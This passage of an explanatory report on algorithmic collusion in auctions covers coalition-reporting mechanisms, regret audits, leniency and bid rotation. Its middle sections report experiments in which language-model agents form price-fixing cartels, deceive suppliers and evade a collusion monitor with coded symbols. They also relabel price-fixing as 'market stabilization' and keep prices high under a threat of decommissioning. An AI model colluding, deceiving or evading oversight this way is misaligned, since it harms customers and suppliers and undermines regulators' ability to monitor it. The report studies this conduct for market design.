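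Idowu and colleagues see attribution as the main difficulty with sanctions, because coordination can emerge without any one agent being responsible for it. In Lee's pricing experiment, for example, Gemini sellers did the most to raise prices but earned less than the sellers that undercut them slightly. A fine based on price would fall mainly on Gemini, and one based on profit mainly on its rivals.

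### Bringing in outsiders

The random third seller lowered prices more than any penalty, although it wasn't designed to undercut the other two. Part of the effect was ordinary competition, since any third seller takes customers. The last row of the table therefore uses a lower competitive price, 1.38 instead of 1.47, and the agents still charged less than that. A regulator may not want prices below the competitive level, and someone has to run the extra seller.

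Kudva and colleagues proved a similar result for auctions. If all bidders' values are drawn independently from one distribution, adding one independent bidder for every colluder makes the expected total value of a second-price auction at least as high as it would have been if the original bidders had all bid honestly. A seller facing a ring of three might therefore do better to recruit three more bidders than to redesign the auction, but recruiting 50 to match a ring of 50 would be much harder.

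An outsider can also disrupt coordination by ignoring the threats that support it. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses a market in which N sellers offer identical products, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and prices run from 0, the competitive level, to 1. At first, software sets every price, and no seller can gain by changing its strategy. Then a person, modelled as a no-regret learner, takes over one seller's pricing. If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most (ln N + 1) / N. That limit is about 0.60 with four sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred.

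A median seller in a large market earns little, because many sellers share the profit. A no-regret learner always captures a substantial share of the available profit, however many rivals it has. If the median seller switched to such a strategy and the price stayed high, it would earn more than before, which contradicts the assumption that it had nothing to gain by switching. The price must therefore fall. With several people, the result no longer depends on what the software does. Five no-regret sellers are enough to hold the average price to about 0.09.

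This theorem is about an idealised person, but some laboratory evidence agrees with it. Collina and colleagues cite two experiments in which prices rose as more sellers adopted algorithms, and a third in which markets that mixed people and algorithms sometimes had lower prices than markets with people alone. In the delegation experiment described earlier, participants also broke up collusion by overriding their algorithms. But software that can tell which sellers are human may still be able to keep prices high. Collina and colleagues show that if the remaining agents adapt to the switch, the price can stay high with any number of sellers.

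### Auditing for regret

Regret audits leave the market as it is and test one seller at a time. In the version by Hartline, Long and Zhang, a seller's algorithm records the price it charged in each round, how much it sold, and how likely it was to choose each other price. Because the algorithm varies its prices at random, the auditor can estimate what other prices would have earned. The seller passes if it could not have done much better, whatever its rivals did. The auditor doesn't need any data from other sellers.

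The audit uses a stricter measure than ordinary regret, called calibrated regret. Instead of comparing the seller's profit with that of one fixed price, it allows a separate replacement for each price:

calibrated regret = the largest possible average of [profit at σ(p) − profit at p]

Here p is the price charged in a round, and σ is a rule that always replaces the same price with the same alternative. Both sellers in Nisan and Zerah's example would fail on this measure, although they had no ordinary regret. They charged 10 in most rounds and 1,000 in a few. Replacing 10 with 8 would have earned about 7 a round on average from the rounds priced at 10, and replacing 1,000 with 993 would have earned about 9.8 from the rest. Making both changes would have raised the average profit from 9.90 to almost 17.

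Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that sellers can exploit the weaker measure, ordinary regret, without agreeing in advance. They construct a market in which one seller steers a common type of no-regret learner into charging high prices, while the ordinary regret of both shrinks towards zero. Two sellers cannot both keep prices above the competitive level if the calibrated regret of each shrinks to zero. A seller could still manipulate a rival that passes the calibrated-regret test, but the manipulator's own calibrated regret would stay high and the audit would catch it.

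The same work makes the audit easier for honest sellers to pass. The original version required an algorithm to try every possible price from time to time, which excluded a shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00. In the new version, the auditor makes the assumption least favourable to the seller about any price it has not charged. If a shop has charged 5 and 10 but never 8, for example, the auditor can assume that a price of 8 would have sold as many units as a price of 5. The seller has to show that its regret would be low even under that assumption.

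An auctioneer could apply the same idea to bidders, and more easily, because it has all the bids and can calculate what any other bid would have earned. Suppose bidders 10 and 9 take turns staying out of the daily two-unit sale. Each day it stays out, bidder 9 could have bought a unit for 8 and made 1, so its regret averages 0.5 a day. Bidder 10 could have made 2 each day it stayed out, so its regret averages 1. An auditor who knew their values would fail them both, even though they have no coalition to report.

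But the auditor doesn't know the bidders' values. If bidder 9 claimed that a unit was worth only 8 to it, it would lose nothing by staying out at a price of 8, so it would pass. Sellers likewise pass if their prices would be competitive for at least one cost that the auditor considers plausible. Hartline and colleagues tested Q-learners that had settled on uncompetitive outcomes. The audit caught them when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but not when the plausible range extended far beyond the true cost. The researchers propose that regulators investigate each industry to narrow the range, which requires some of the case-by-case work that an automatic test was meant to avoid.

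A bidder that never wins would pass the audit even if the auditor knew its value. Bidder 8 gives up no profit by bidding low, so it has no regret, although its bid sets the price the winners pay. A bidder can therefore have low regret, meaning it isn't sacrificing profit in the current round, even if the seller isn't getting a competitive price.

The audit can also flag a firm that isn't coordinating with anyone, because badly designed software can have high regret too. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable, because good algorithms are easy to obtain and a firm that wants profit has little reason to use a bad one. They also acknowledge that their guarantees require a lot of data, so the audit suits online markets with frequent sales better than a government that awards a few road contracts a year. A disclosure rule could reveal that two sellers use the same pricing software, but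 the audit would not, because it examines one seller's results at a time.

### Protecting the first agent to break ranks

Competition authorities offer leniency programmes that turn cartel members against one another by sparing the first to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest extending this to software, so that the first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its records would escape sanctions.

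Idowu and colleagues point out, however, that leniency assumes a colluder knows what it is doing, and that a learning algorithm may contain nothing that represents collusion. An agent that has learned to keep its prices high may therefore be unable to confess, just as it may be unable to report its coalition.

Banerjee's proposal avoids this by rewarding a price cut instead of a confession. The platform promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if its rivals respond by cutting theirs. In the market that Calvano and co-authors studied, undercutting the monopoly price was profitable until the rival retaliated. If the platform covered the loss from retaliation, the cut would be profitable even for a very patient seller. Every seller would then want to cut first, and prices should fall to the competitive level without the platform paying anything.

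That prediction depends on sellers understanding the promise. A Q-learner responds only to payoffs it has experienced, so the platform might have to pay out many times before the algorithm learned that price cuts were safe. Sellers might also take turns raising prices and cutting them to collect the money, a danger that Idowu and colleagues raise for leniency in general. The platform would also have to judge whether a rival's lower price was punishment or ordinary competition, which can look identical.

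An AI agent can also escape its record more easily than a truck maker can. A developer can copy an agent, change it slightly and release it under a new name, and Idowu and colleagues note that nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a different one. A suspended seller could return the same day, and a bidder labelled as a colluder could re-enter with no history. An operator that relies on past behaviour therefore has to identify the firm that owns each agent and attach the record to that firm.

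## What learning agents would report

A learning agent can treat the coalition report like a bid, as another choice whose payoff it learns by trial and error. The report it learns to make depends on whose profit its reward includes.

### Two independent bidders

Suppose bidders 10 and 9 in the two-unit sale each care only about their own profit. Everyone bids honestly, and bidders 8 and 1 submit independent reports. The seller knows that nobody values a unit at more than 10, so two units are worth at most 20 to any coalition, and t = 20 is large enough for Chen and Micali's proof. A bidder that names an unwilling partner pays 40, and the partner receives 20. If bidders 10 and 9 name each other, they pay a total of 9 for two units, and the table is based on the assumption that they split this equally.

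| Coalition reports | Bidder 10's profit | Bidder 9's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither names the other | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Only bidder 10 names bidder 9 | −40 | 20 | −20 |
| Only bidder 9 names bidder 10 | 20 | −40 | −20 |
| Each names the other | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

Bidders 9 and 10 would each earn more if they named each other than if both named nobody. But each does better by naming nobody, whatever the other does. If bidder 9 names nobody, bidder 10 makes 2 by doing the same and loses 40 by naming bidder 9. If bidder 9 names bidder 10, bidder 10 makes 5.5 by naming it back and 20 by naming nobody. The same reasoning applies to bidder 9, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

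The argument extends to any number of bidders and any bids. Compare a report that names somebody with an honest bid and an independent report:

- If anyone it names does not name it back, the bidder pays a fine. An independent report avoids the fine, keeps any compensation the bidder would have received, and never makes a loss.
- If everyone it names does name it back, an independent report brings 20 for each of them. Naming them back gives up that money for, at most, the value of one unit.

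Naming anyone is therefore strictly dominated whenever t exceeds every bidder's value. By Nisan and Zerah's theorem, domination-avoiding agents should almost stop naming others. They don't have to wait for their rivals to learn, because from the first round, naming someone is worse than an independent report.

This conclusion is derived from the rules of Chen and Micali's auction, which no published experiment appears to have run with learning agents. It also depends on the auction's fines, so Deckelbaum and Micali's later mechanism, which works without high fines, would need its own analysis.

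With lower fines, independent learners could pose as a coalition. If t were 4, bidders 10 and 9 would each do better by naming the other back than by collecting 4 for a denial. They could then settle on naming each other and pay the coalition's price, which would cut the seller's revenue from 16 to 9. The high fines that make the design look impractical also prevent this.

### Learning under threat of fines

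Agents that learn by trial and error would lose a lot while discovering this. Each of the four bidders can name any combination of the other three, so each has eight possible coalition reports, seven of which name somebody. With ten bidders, each would have 512.

Suppose all four bidders bid honestly and usually submit independent reports, but each picks one of the eight reports at random 10 percent of the time. Somebody then names a partner in about 31 percent of rounds, and nearly all of those sales collapse. The average bidder pays 5.70 a round in fines and receives 2.85 in compensation. Its net loss of 2.85 is more than even bidder 10 earns from an honest sale. The seller collects about 22.5 a round, half of it from fines, compared with 16 when everyone is honest. The seller would profit from these random reports, and few firms would let their software learn this way with real money.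 They would train it in a simulation or write the coalition report themselves.

Large fines also weaken the guarantees for no-regret learners, such as Hartline's bound of about 0.31 after 10,000 rounds for a learner with 11 possible bids. If that learner must also choose one of eight coalition reports, it has 88 possible actions. Its payoff could range from −120, if it names three unwilling partners, to 60, if the other three all name it. The bound after 10,000 rounds rises to about 7.6 and returns to 0.31 only after about 6 million rounds. This is a worst case, and a learner should respond to a fine of 40 much sooner. But a learner tuned to such large payoffs adjusts in small steps, so it would be slow to respond to the payoff differences of 1 or 2 that depend on its bid.

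Q-learners can keep choosing strictly dominated actions, as they did in Banchio and Mantegazza's common-pot game. But a lone contributor there lost only 0.20 a round, so the learners were slow to correct the mistake. With a learning rate of 0.05 and no weight on future profit, a learner that valued contributing at 3.60, the payoff when both contribute, would have to contribute alone for 43 rounds before its estimate fell below 2, the payoff when neither does.

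The same mistake brings a much larger penalty in the reporting game. Suppose bidder 10 has the same settings and still estimates that naming bidder 9 is worth 5.5. One fine cuts the estimate to about 3.2, and a second cuts it to 1.1, below the 2 that bidder 10 earns from an independent report. Unless both bidders returned to naming each other at almost the same time, the first to try would soon give up. False naming should therefore be rarer than contributing was in the pot game, though only an experiment could show how rare.

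### Programs that share a profit

Suppose one company runs bidders 10 and 9 and rewards both programs for their joint profit. The last column of the table then applies, and its best result is 10, when each bidder names the other. But the dominant strategy in the theorem, as Chen and Micali put it, is for the coalition "to instruct each of its members" to report truthfully, and two programs that learn separately have no one to instruct them.

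Neither report is dominant for either program. If its partner names it, naming the partner back raises their joint profit from −20 to 10, but if its partner names nobody, naming the partner lowers their joint profit from 3 to −20. Naming the partner therefore raises expected joint profit only if the partner does the same at least 43 percent of the time. Two programs that start by naming nobody may keep doing so, even though they belong to a coalition and care only about its profit.

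They have even less reason to change once they have learned to bid strategically. If bidder 9 stays out of the sale, the pair earns 9 with independent reports. Reporting the coalition would add only 1, while a failed attempt would leave them 29 worse off than they are now. The seller would gain more than the pair, since its revenue would rise from 2 to 9.

The company can solve the problem by writing the correct coalition report into both programs and letting them learn only how to bid. Coalition reports therefore work better for programs with a common owner than for programs that must work out who their partners are.

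### Agents that agree on prices

Agents with separate owners can also make agreements if they can exchange messages. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, using a market where buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when their offers meet. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. The researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ran the sellers, which could message one another in ten sessions but not in another ten. Their instructions never suggested colluding.

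Sellers who could exchange messages asked for higher prices, and their prices grew more alike during a session. A second model, which read their private plans but not their messages, also found more coordination. The effect on trades was less clear. The average trade price was 90.52 dollars with messages and 87.71 without, and the margins of error overlapped. Sellers with messages made less total profit, about 451 dollars compared with 613, though chance could explain that difference too. The study provides stronger evidence that language models try to collude when they can talk than that they collude effectively.

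How the sellers responded to supervision matters more for coalition reports. In some sessions, the researchers warned sellers that they would lose their licences if caught colluding, and another agent checked their messages. When it found blatant collusion, it limited all sellers to messages of five characters. Some then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, that could signal how to move prices. One seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Supervision still worked to some extent, as the average trade price fell to 86.24 dollars.

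Supervision stopped working when the sellers' instructions included a threat from the chief executive to decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy margins. The average trade price rose to 96.26 dollars without supervision and was 96.16 with it. An agent filling in a coalition report would also have instructions from its owner, and in this experiment the owner's threat had more effect than the regulator's.

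Agents can reach the same price with or without an agreement. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers announced their own price changes, matched one another's increases and were all charging 15 by the tenth turn. In another, the sellers agreed on a price of 15 in the first turn and openly discussed working together to avoid price wars. Only the sellers in the second simulation had an agreement to report.

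Newer models have made such deals while running simulated businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives each model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. In a version called the Arena, several models compete at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

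The tendency has not grown with every new model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three models in four Arena games. But all three deceived their suppliers, so the lack of collusion doesn't make the models' reports trustworthy.

An agreement also does not make its members a coalition in Chen and Micali's sense, because each may still care only about its own profit. In a test that Reece (2026) summarises, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that three rival models sell drinks for no less than $2.15. They had all paid $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers.

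Breaking an agreement to report one another would pay much better. If bidders 10 and 9 had promised to name each other, they would both keep the promise in a single auction only if bidder 9 stood to lose more than 15.5 by breaking it, and bidder 10 more than 14.5. Binding contracts could impose such losses, but emails can't, so agents like Sol would be unwise to report their cartel. In repeated auctions, however, they might be able to punish a broken promise later.

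### Knowing and admitting a partnership

An agent also needs to know who its partners are. In Aryal and Gabrielli's version of the model, every bidder knows how all the bidders divide into coalitions. Software can easily lack this information, since a company might not give one of its bidding programs any information about another. In the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the models emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If bidders in an auction did the same, an agent with a partner might not know which registered bidder to name, and a wrong guess would cost it 40.

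In some arrangements, only one participant could describe the coordination. Bichler and colleagues matched language models with simple programs that undercut the rival's last price. The models learned to set a high price for the programs to follow, which kept both sides' prices above cost. An undercutting program follows a fixed rule and has no representation of a partner, so any question about its coalition would have to go to its owner.

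Language models that make explicit deals often recognise them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning before it accepted a proposal to coordinate prices. The model considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, then concluded that "tacit price coordination" was not against the rules. It accepted the proposal by message, so the coordination was in fact explicit. It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". An agent like this has the information for a coalition report, but how it describes the arrangement may depend on what it expects to happen next.

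Fable 5 showed a similar pattern. It called one plan "technically collusion" and went ahead with it. In another case, it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later in the same run considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". Such an agent could easily evade a vague question about whether it was cooperating with competitors. Evasion is harder in Chen and Micali's auction, because the agent must either name a particular bidder or not.

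Even a precise question can miss the conduct that raises prices. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which Fable 5 refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. If it kept to that plan, it could report that it was acting independently without lying, although it had heard the cartel's proposal and meant to benefit from it. Its rivals could not safely name it as a coalition member either, since it had refused to join them.

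The auction relies on agents' self-interest rather than on their valuing honesty, which may suit these models. Andon Labs concluded that Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse unethical actions out of fear of the consequences rather than on principle. Such an agent would report its coalition honestly out of self-interest if it shared its partners' profit and trusted the seller not to punish the coalition. The vending experiments didn't test this, because they offered no reward for reporting a partnership. The models also often realised they were in a simulation, and some used this to justify colluding.

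The report must also bind the agent's owner, who would pay any fine and might face legal trouble over an admission, but who may not know about the deal. Suppose bidders 10 and 9, both AI agents, agree by email to share their profits. Bidder 9's owner doesn't know this and insists that its reports name nobody. Bidder 10 reports the deal honestly, the seller sees that the reports disagree, and bidder 10's owner is fined 40 for a true report. The seller can't distinguish it from a false accusation, because the rules compare the reports only with each other. Owners would therefore need to read their agents' messages before a sale, or forbid them from making such deals.

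### Recognising a dominant strategy

Language models could avoid costly experiments by working out the best report from the rules. No one seems to have tested this for coalition reports. The nearest evidence is *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; latest version September 2026), which tested five models in auctions that economists had already run with people. Each auction had three bidders, all run by the same model and each told to maximise its expected profit.

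The table shows the average error in bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid, in auctions where bidders' values were independent. The theoretically correct bid is the bidder's own value in the second-price auction and two-thirds of that value in the first-price auction. The researchers reconstructed the figures for human bidders from published summaries of earlier experiments.

| Bidders | Error in second-price auctions | Error in first-price auctions |
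|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 38.2% |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly in both formats. In auctions where the price rises step by step until one bidder is left, it stated the dominant strategy immediately and never completed the procedure. Stronger reasoning models have come out since its release in August 2025. Working out a dominant strategy from clearly stated rules is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for current models, although many businesses may still choose cheaper ones.

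The weaker models' mistakes would also cost a seller more than people's do. In second-price auctions, people mostly err by bidding above their value, which tends to raise the price. Among bids that missed the model's value by more than 2 percent, 81 percent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low. If bidder 8 in the two-unit sale bid 8.7 percent below its value, the price would fall from 8 to about 7.3 without any coordination.

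GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid more honestly when the researchers described the sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out of a rising-price auction. Shah and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they repeated the auctions and showed bidders the earlier results. A seller who wanted such models to understand coalition reports would do better to explain the fines clearly than to expect the models to learn from paying them.

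Second-price auctions are also an easier test, because textbooks have long explained why honest bidding is best for every lone bidder, whereas the best coalition report depends on the agent's goal. An agent that reasons well and wants only its own profit will name nobody, and will deny any partner that names it, even if the two have an agreement. Agents that reason better will reveal their cartel to the seller only if they have also been told to count one another's profit as their own.

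## Whether the guarantee survives repeated auctions

Chen and Micali's guarantee covers a single auction, but advertising and electricity markets hold repeated auctions with mostly the same bidders. Aryal and Gabrielli worry that repeating the design could encourage collusion, but they leave the problem to future research.

Honest reporting in every round is still an equilibrium, because no bidder gains by deviating if the others will report honestly regardless. But once rivals can react to earlier rounds, honesty is no longer the best reply to every strategy they might use, and other equilibria exist.

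### Taking turns

The rotation described earlier, in which bidders 10 and 9 take turns staying out and truthfully submit independent reports, can last if bidder 10's discount factor is at least 2/7 (about 0.29) and bidder 9's is at least 1/7. Returning to honest bidding for one day, rather than permanently, is enough to deter cheating. If bidder 10 bids on its day off, it gains 2 that day but makes 7 less on its next turn, so its threshold is still 2/7. Most of the Q-learners in the experiments have discount factors of 0.95 or more, far above both thresholds.

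Bidder 8, which always bids honestly, gains the most from the rotation. Each day it wins a unit at a price of 1 and makes a profit of 7. Before the rotation, it made nothing.

The fines have no effect, however large t is, because no bidder names another. Hiding the results would not help the seller either. On its turn, bidder 10 pays 1 if bidder 9 stays out and 8 if bidder 9 bids, so bidder 10 can tell from its own payment whether bidder 9 cheated.

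### Naming a false partner

Coalition reports also make a new arrangement possible. Bidders 10 and 9 could name each other in every round and split the coalition's charge of 9 equally, although each still cares only about its own profit. With t at 20, bidder 9 would gain 15.5 in a single round by denying bidder 10. But if both then submitted independent reports for good, it would make 1 a round instead of 4.5, a loss of 3.5 in every later round. The false reports can continue if

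3.5γ / (1 − γ) ≥ 15.5, or γ ≥ 15.5 / 19 ≈ 0.82.

The threshold for bidder 10 is slightly lower, at about 0.81. For other values of t, bidder 9's threshold is (t − 4.5) / (t − 1). It rises with t but never reaches 1, so no finite fine deters bidders that are patient enough. At t = 100, it is about 0.96. To deter a bidder with a discount factor of 0.99, the seller would need t to exceed 351. A bidder that named an unwilling partner would then owe more than 702, while the sale raises 16 when everyone is honest.

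Bidder 8 could also join. If all three named one another and took turns sitting out, one per round, the two winners would share a charge of 1. A bidder who denied both partners would get 40, so the bidders would need to be more patient, with a discount factor of about 0.90. The table gives average results per round for t = 20.

| Conduct | Profit of 10 | Profit of 9 | Profit of 8 | Revenue | Total value | Discount factor needed |
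|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports and bids | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 19 | Any |
| 10 and 9 take turns | 4.5 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 17.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 and 9 name each other | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 0.82 |
| All three name one another and take turns | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5 | 1 | 18 | 0.90 |

Bidders in an ordinary second-price auction can take turns, but they cannot use false naming. In this example, the extra report therefore gives patient bidders another way to avoid competing, as Aryal and Gabrielli worried. Even so, raising the fines could leave the seller worse off. When only bidders 10 and 9 coordinate, the seller earns 9 under false naming and the units go to the right bidders. If higher fines led the pair to take turns instead, revenue would fall to 2 and some units would go to the wrong bidder.

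False naming is also hard to begin without messages. Suppose bidder 10 falsely names bidder 9 to invite it to do the same. Bidder 10 pays 40 and gives up the profit of 2 it would have made. Even if bidder 9 names it back from the next round on, bidder 10 needs 12 rounds of extra profit to recover the loss. Bidder 9 may not recognise the 20 it receives as an invitation, and if it does, it may prefer to wait for another invitation.

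If its rivals do not react, a true coalition still has a reason to report itself. If bidders 10 and 9 share their profits, they earn 10 a round by reporting honestly and an average of 8.5 by taking turns. But two coalitions that meet repeatedly can take turns with each other, just as two lone bidders can.

### Bid rotation when values change

The bidders in the example can coordinate easily because their values never change. When values vary, a fixed rota often gives a turn to a bidder who hardly wants the goods. Aoyagi's *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (2003) shows how two bidders can do better than a fixed rota without paying each other.

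In Aoyagi's scheme, both bidders tell a mediator what the item is worth to them before each auction. The mediator instructs the one with the higher value to bid the seller's minimum price and the other to stay out. Each would be tempted to exaggerate, so the higher the value the winner reported, the more likely the other bidder is to get priority for a fixed number of later auctions. If either bidder disobeys the mediator, both permanently go back to bidding as they would in a single auction.

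Aoyagi calculates bidders' gains in a first-price auction with no minimum price and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bidders who collude using past reports make 88.6 percent of the most they could make, compared with 75 percent under the best scheme that ignores past reports and 50 percent without collusion. A discount factor of 0.95 is enough to achieve this result.

Bidders who talk to a mediator are not coordinating tacitly, but the scheme can work without one. In a first-price auction, each bidder can bid slightly more than the minimum, by an amount that reveals its value. Aoyagi proves that if values are private and the seller announces the winning bid, sufficiently patient bidders can make almost as much this way as with a mediator. Rachmilevitch (2013, *Endogenous bid rotation in repeated auctions*) constructs another scheme for two bidders, which earns them more than simple turn-taking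 and needs no messages, payments or shared random signal.

Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz find that bidders who do not communicate can do better than rotation but cannot take the whole surplus. They can get closer as their number grows, and large cartels can take nearly all of it. In the pricing experiments, larger groups of agents found coordination harder. Both results can hold because the theory describes what a group could sustain once it had settled on a scheme, while the experiments test whether agents settle on one.

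Rotation can also be hard to see in the records. Aryal and Gabrielli's estimate of the rent depends on California highway contractors not rotating, so they plotted when each suspected ring member took part in auctions. They saw no pattern, but acknowledged that bidders could coordinate in subtler ways. A visible pattern would not have been strong evidence of collusion either, since a firm that already has plenty of work has a legitimate reason to let others win for a while.

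### What the seller reveals

The seller decides how much bidders learn after each round. *Should Auctions Be Transparent?* (Bergemann and Hörner, 2010) studies repeated first-price auctions in which each bidder's value is high or low, stays the same across rounds, and is known only to that bidder. Patient bidders can take turns winning even if each learns only whether it won. The paper sets such schemes aside and considers only strategies that depend solely on what bidders believe about one another's values.

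Keeping bids secret helps the seller in that setting. If bids are public, a bidder with a high value may bid low to pass as one with a low value, so that its rivals bid less later. With enough bidders, there is an equilibrium in which everyone does this and revenue is low. If bidders learn only whether they won, no such equilibrium exists, and revenue approaches the most that any auction without a minimum price could raise as bidders become more patient. But governments often cannot keep bids secret. Bergemann and Hörner note that American public agencies generally have to disclose who bid for a contract and on what terms.

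Simple learning software can call for the opposite policy. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that bids in first-price auctions rose when their Q-learners received enough information to work out what they would have earned with a different bid. A seller would therefore want to reveal more to software that is slow to detect missed profits, and less to agents that could use the information to police one another.

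The seller could also conceal bidders' names. *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* shows that collusion without communication becomes impossible if bidders' strategies never single out a rival by name. Coalition reports make anonymity harder because bidders must name their partners. The seller could issue new pseudonyms for every sale. Partners that communicate could share theirs, while agents that never communicate would struggle to name each other. In the two-unit sale, though, bidders 10 and 9 could still take turns, because they could learn all they needed from their bills.

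### Learning to punish in an electricity market

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, studied the separate question of whether learning agents find such arrangements on their own. They simulated four generators selling power on a grid with seven connection points. In each round, every generator chose how steeply its asking price rose with its output. The market operator picked the cheapest combination of offers that the power lines could carry and set a price at each point. Generators saw these prices and their own output and profit, but not their rivals' bids.

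Each generator used a neural network that learned over 100,000 rounds, with a discount factor of 0.99. The generators trained in 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, how much costs varied, and whether the lines limited the flow of power. Prices rose furthest above the competitive level when the lines limited the flow.

Since a generator in the right place on a congested grid can charge a high price without any coordination, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for three further signs:

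- **Punishment.** They forced one generator to make the most profitable bid for the current round and checked whether the others cut their own bids, reduced its profit and later returned to their old bids.
- **Dependence on foresight.** They retrained the generators with a very low discount factor and almost no memory, and checked whether signs of coordination weakened.
- **Unused opportunities.** They let the generators take turns choosing the bid with the highest immediate profit. Under tacit coordination, the first to switch should gain at first but end up with less than before.

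They applied these tests to three of the markets, chosen because they looked suspicious and suited the tests. The two markets with low demand showed all three signs. In one of them, one generator barely joined the punishment, but the other two generators reacted strongly enough without it. The third market, with medium demand, had high prices but showed none of the signs. The researchers attribute those prices to the limits of the grid.

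This is evidence that bidders in a repeated auction can learn something like punishment without being instructed to. It does not show how often they do, because the researchers picked the markets they tested. When the generators lost their memory and foresight, they stopped responding to deviations, but their bids did not consistently fall, so part of the overcharge probably came from the grid. The grid was small, and demand and costs never changed. During training, the part of the software that judged each generator's bids could use information from the whole market, which competing firms would not normally share.

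The apparent punishment may also be ordinary price competition, since a seller that only wants the highest profit today will often cut its own price when a rival does. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, estimate that such reactions made up a third to a half of what looked like punishment in their own pricing experiment. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did not subtract these reactions. Their foresight test can't distinguish the two explanations, because an agent without memory can't react to a rival's cut for any reason. The unused opportunities are better evidence, because an agent that always took the highest immediate profit would have used them, but poor exploration could also explain them.

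Arslan and colleagues' main experiment suggests that regularly changing agents' rivals could keep prices down, whatever the explanation for high prices. They randomly assigned Q-learning pricing agents either to keep the same rival throughout or to change rivals regularly. Keeping the same rival raised average profits during training by 27 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and profits rose in all 20 comparisons. Prices rose even when agents could not see their rival's prices and so could not have punished a price cut.

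A platform that decides who competes with whom could therefore reshuffle its agents. A seller holding many auctions at once could also reshuffle its bidders, but a seller with a single sale and the same four bidders could not.

### Whether simple learners would find these schemes

Simple learners may never discover turn-taking or false naming. The domination-avoiding agents that Nisan and Zerah study would nearly stop naming false partners. They would also stop taking turns, even if they tracked whose turn it was, because staying out earns less than an honest bid in every round.

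Q-learners can give up profit now for more later, but they also need some memory to take turns winning. Banchio and Skrzypacz's second-price bidders had no memory. The researchers left out agents that remember who won the last auction, partly because they think that design steers bidders towards tacit collusion. Some bidders in Rawat's experiments did have memory, and patience lowered second-price revenue only modestly.

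Human bidders also seem to find repetition a poor substitute for a deal. *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, by Agranov and Yariv, describes laboratory auctions in which bidders who could talk and pay one another bought the item for about the minimum price more than 70 percent of the time, even though their promises were not binding. Repeated auctions generally produced less collusion.

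For agents that learn by trial and error, false naming is much harder to discover than turn-taking. Suppose, as before, that each bidder picks its coalition report at random 10 percent of the time. For every round in which bidders 10 and 9 happen to name only each other, there are about 73 in which bidder 10 names only bidder 9, bidder 9 names nobody, and bidder 10 is fined.

Bidder 10 loses only 2 by trying a day off, and bidder 9 loses only 1. On these numbers, learning agents are more likely to find the arrangement that fines cannot prevent. Banchio and Mantegazza's advertisers learned to stay out of each other's auctions even without memory.

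## What honest reports cost, and who pays

In the two-unit sale, the seller gives up a rent of 7 so that bidders 10 and 9 report their coalition honestly. Whether this is worthwhile for the seller depends on who belongs to the coalition and what its members would have done if they had not been asked to report it. The table compares a coalition that hides in an ordinary second-price auction with the same coalition when it reports honestly.

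| Coalition | Revenue if it hides | Revenue if it reports | Total value if it hides | Total value if it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 and 9 | 2 | 9 | 18 | 19 |
| 10 and 8 | 2 | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| 10, 9 and 8 | 2 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

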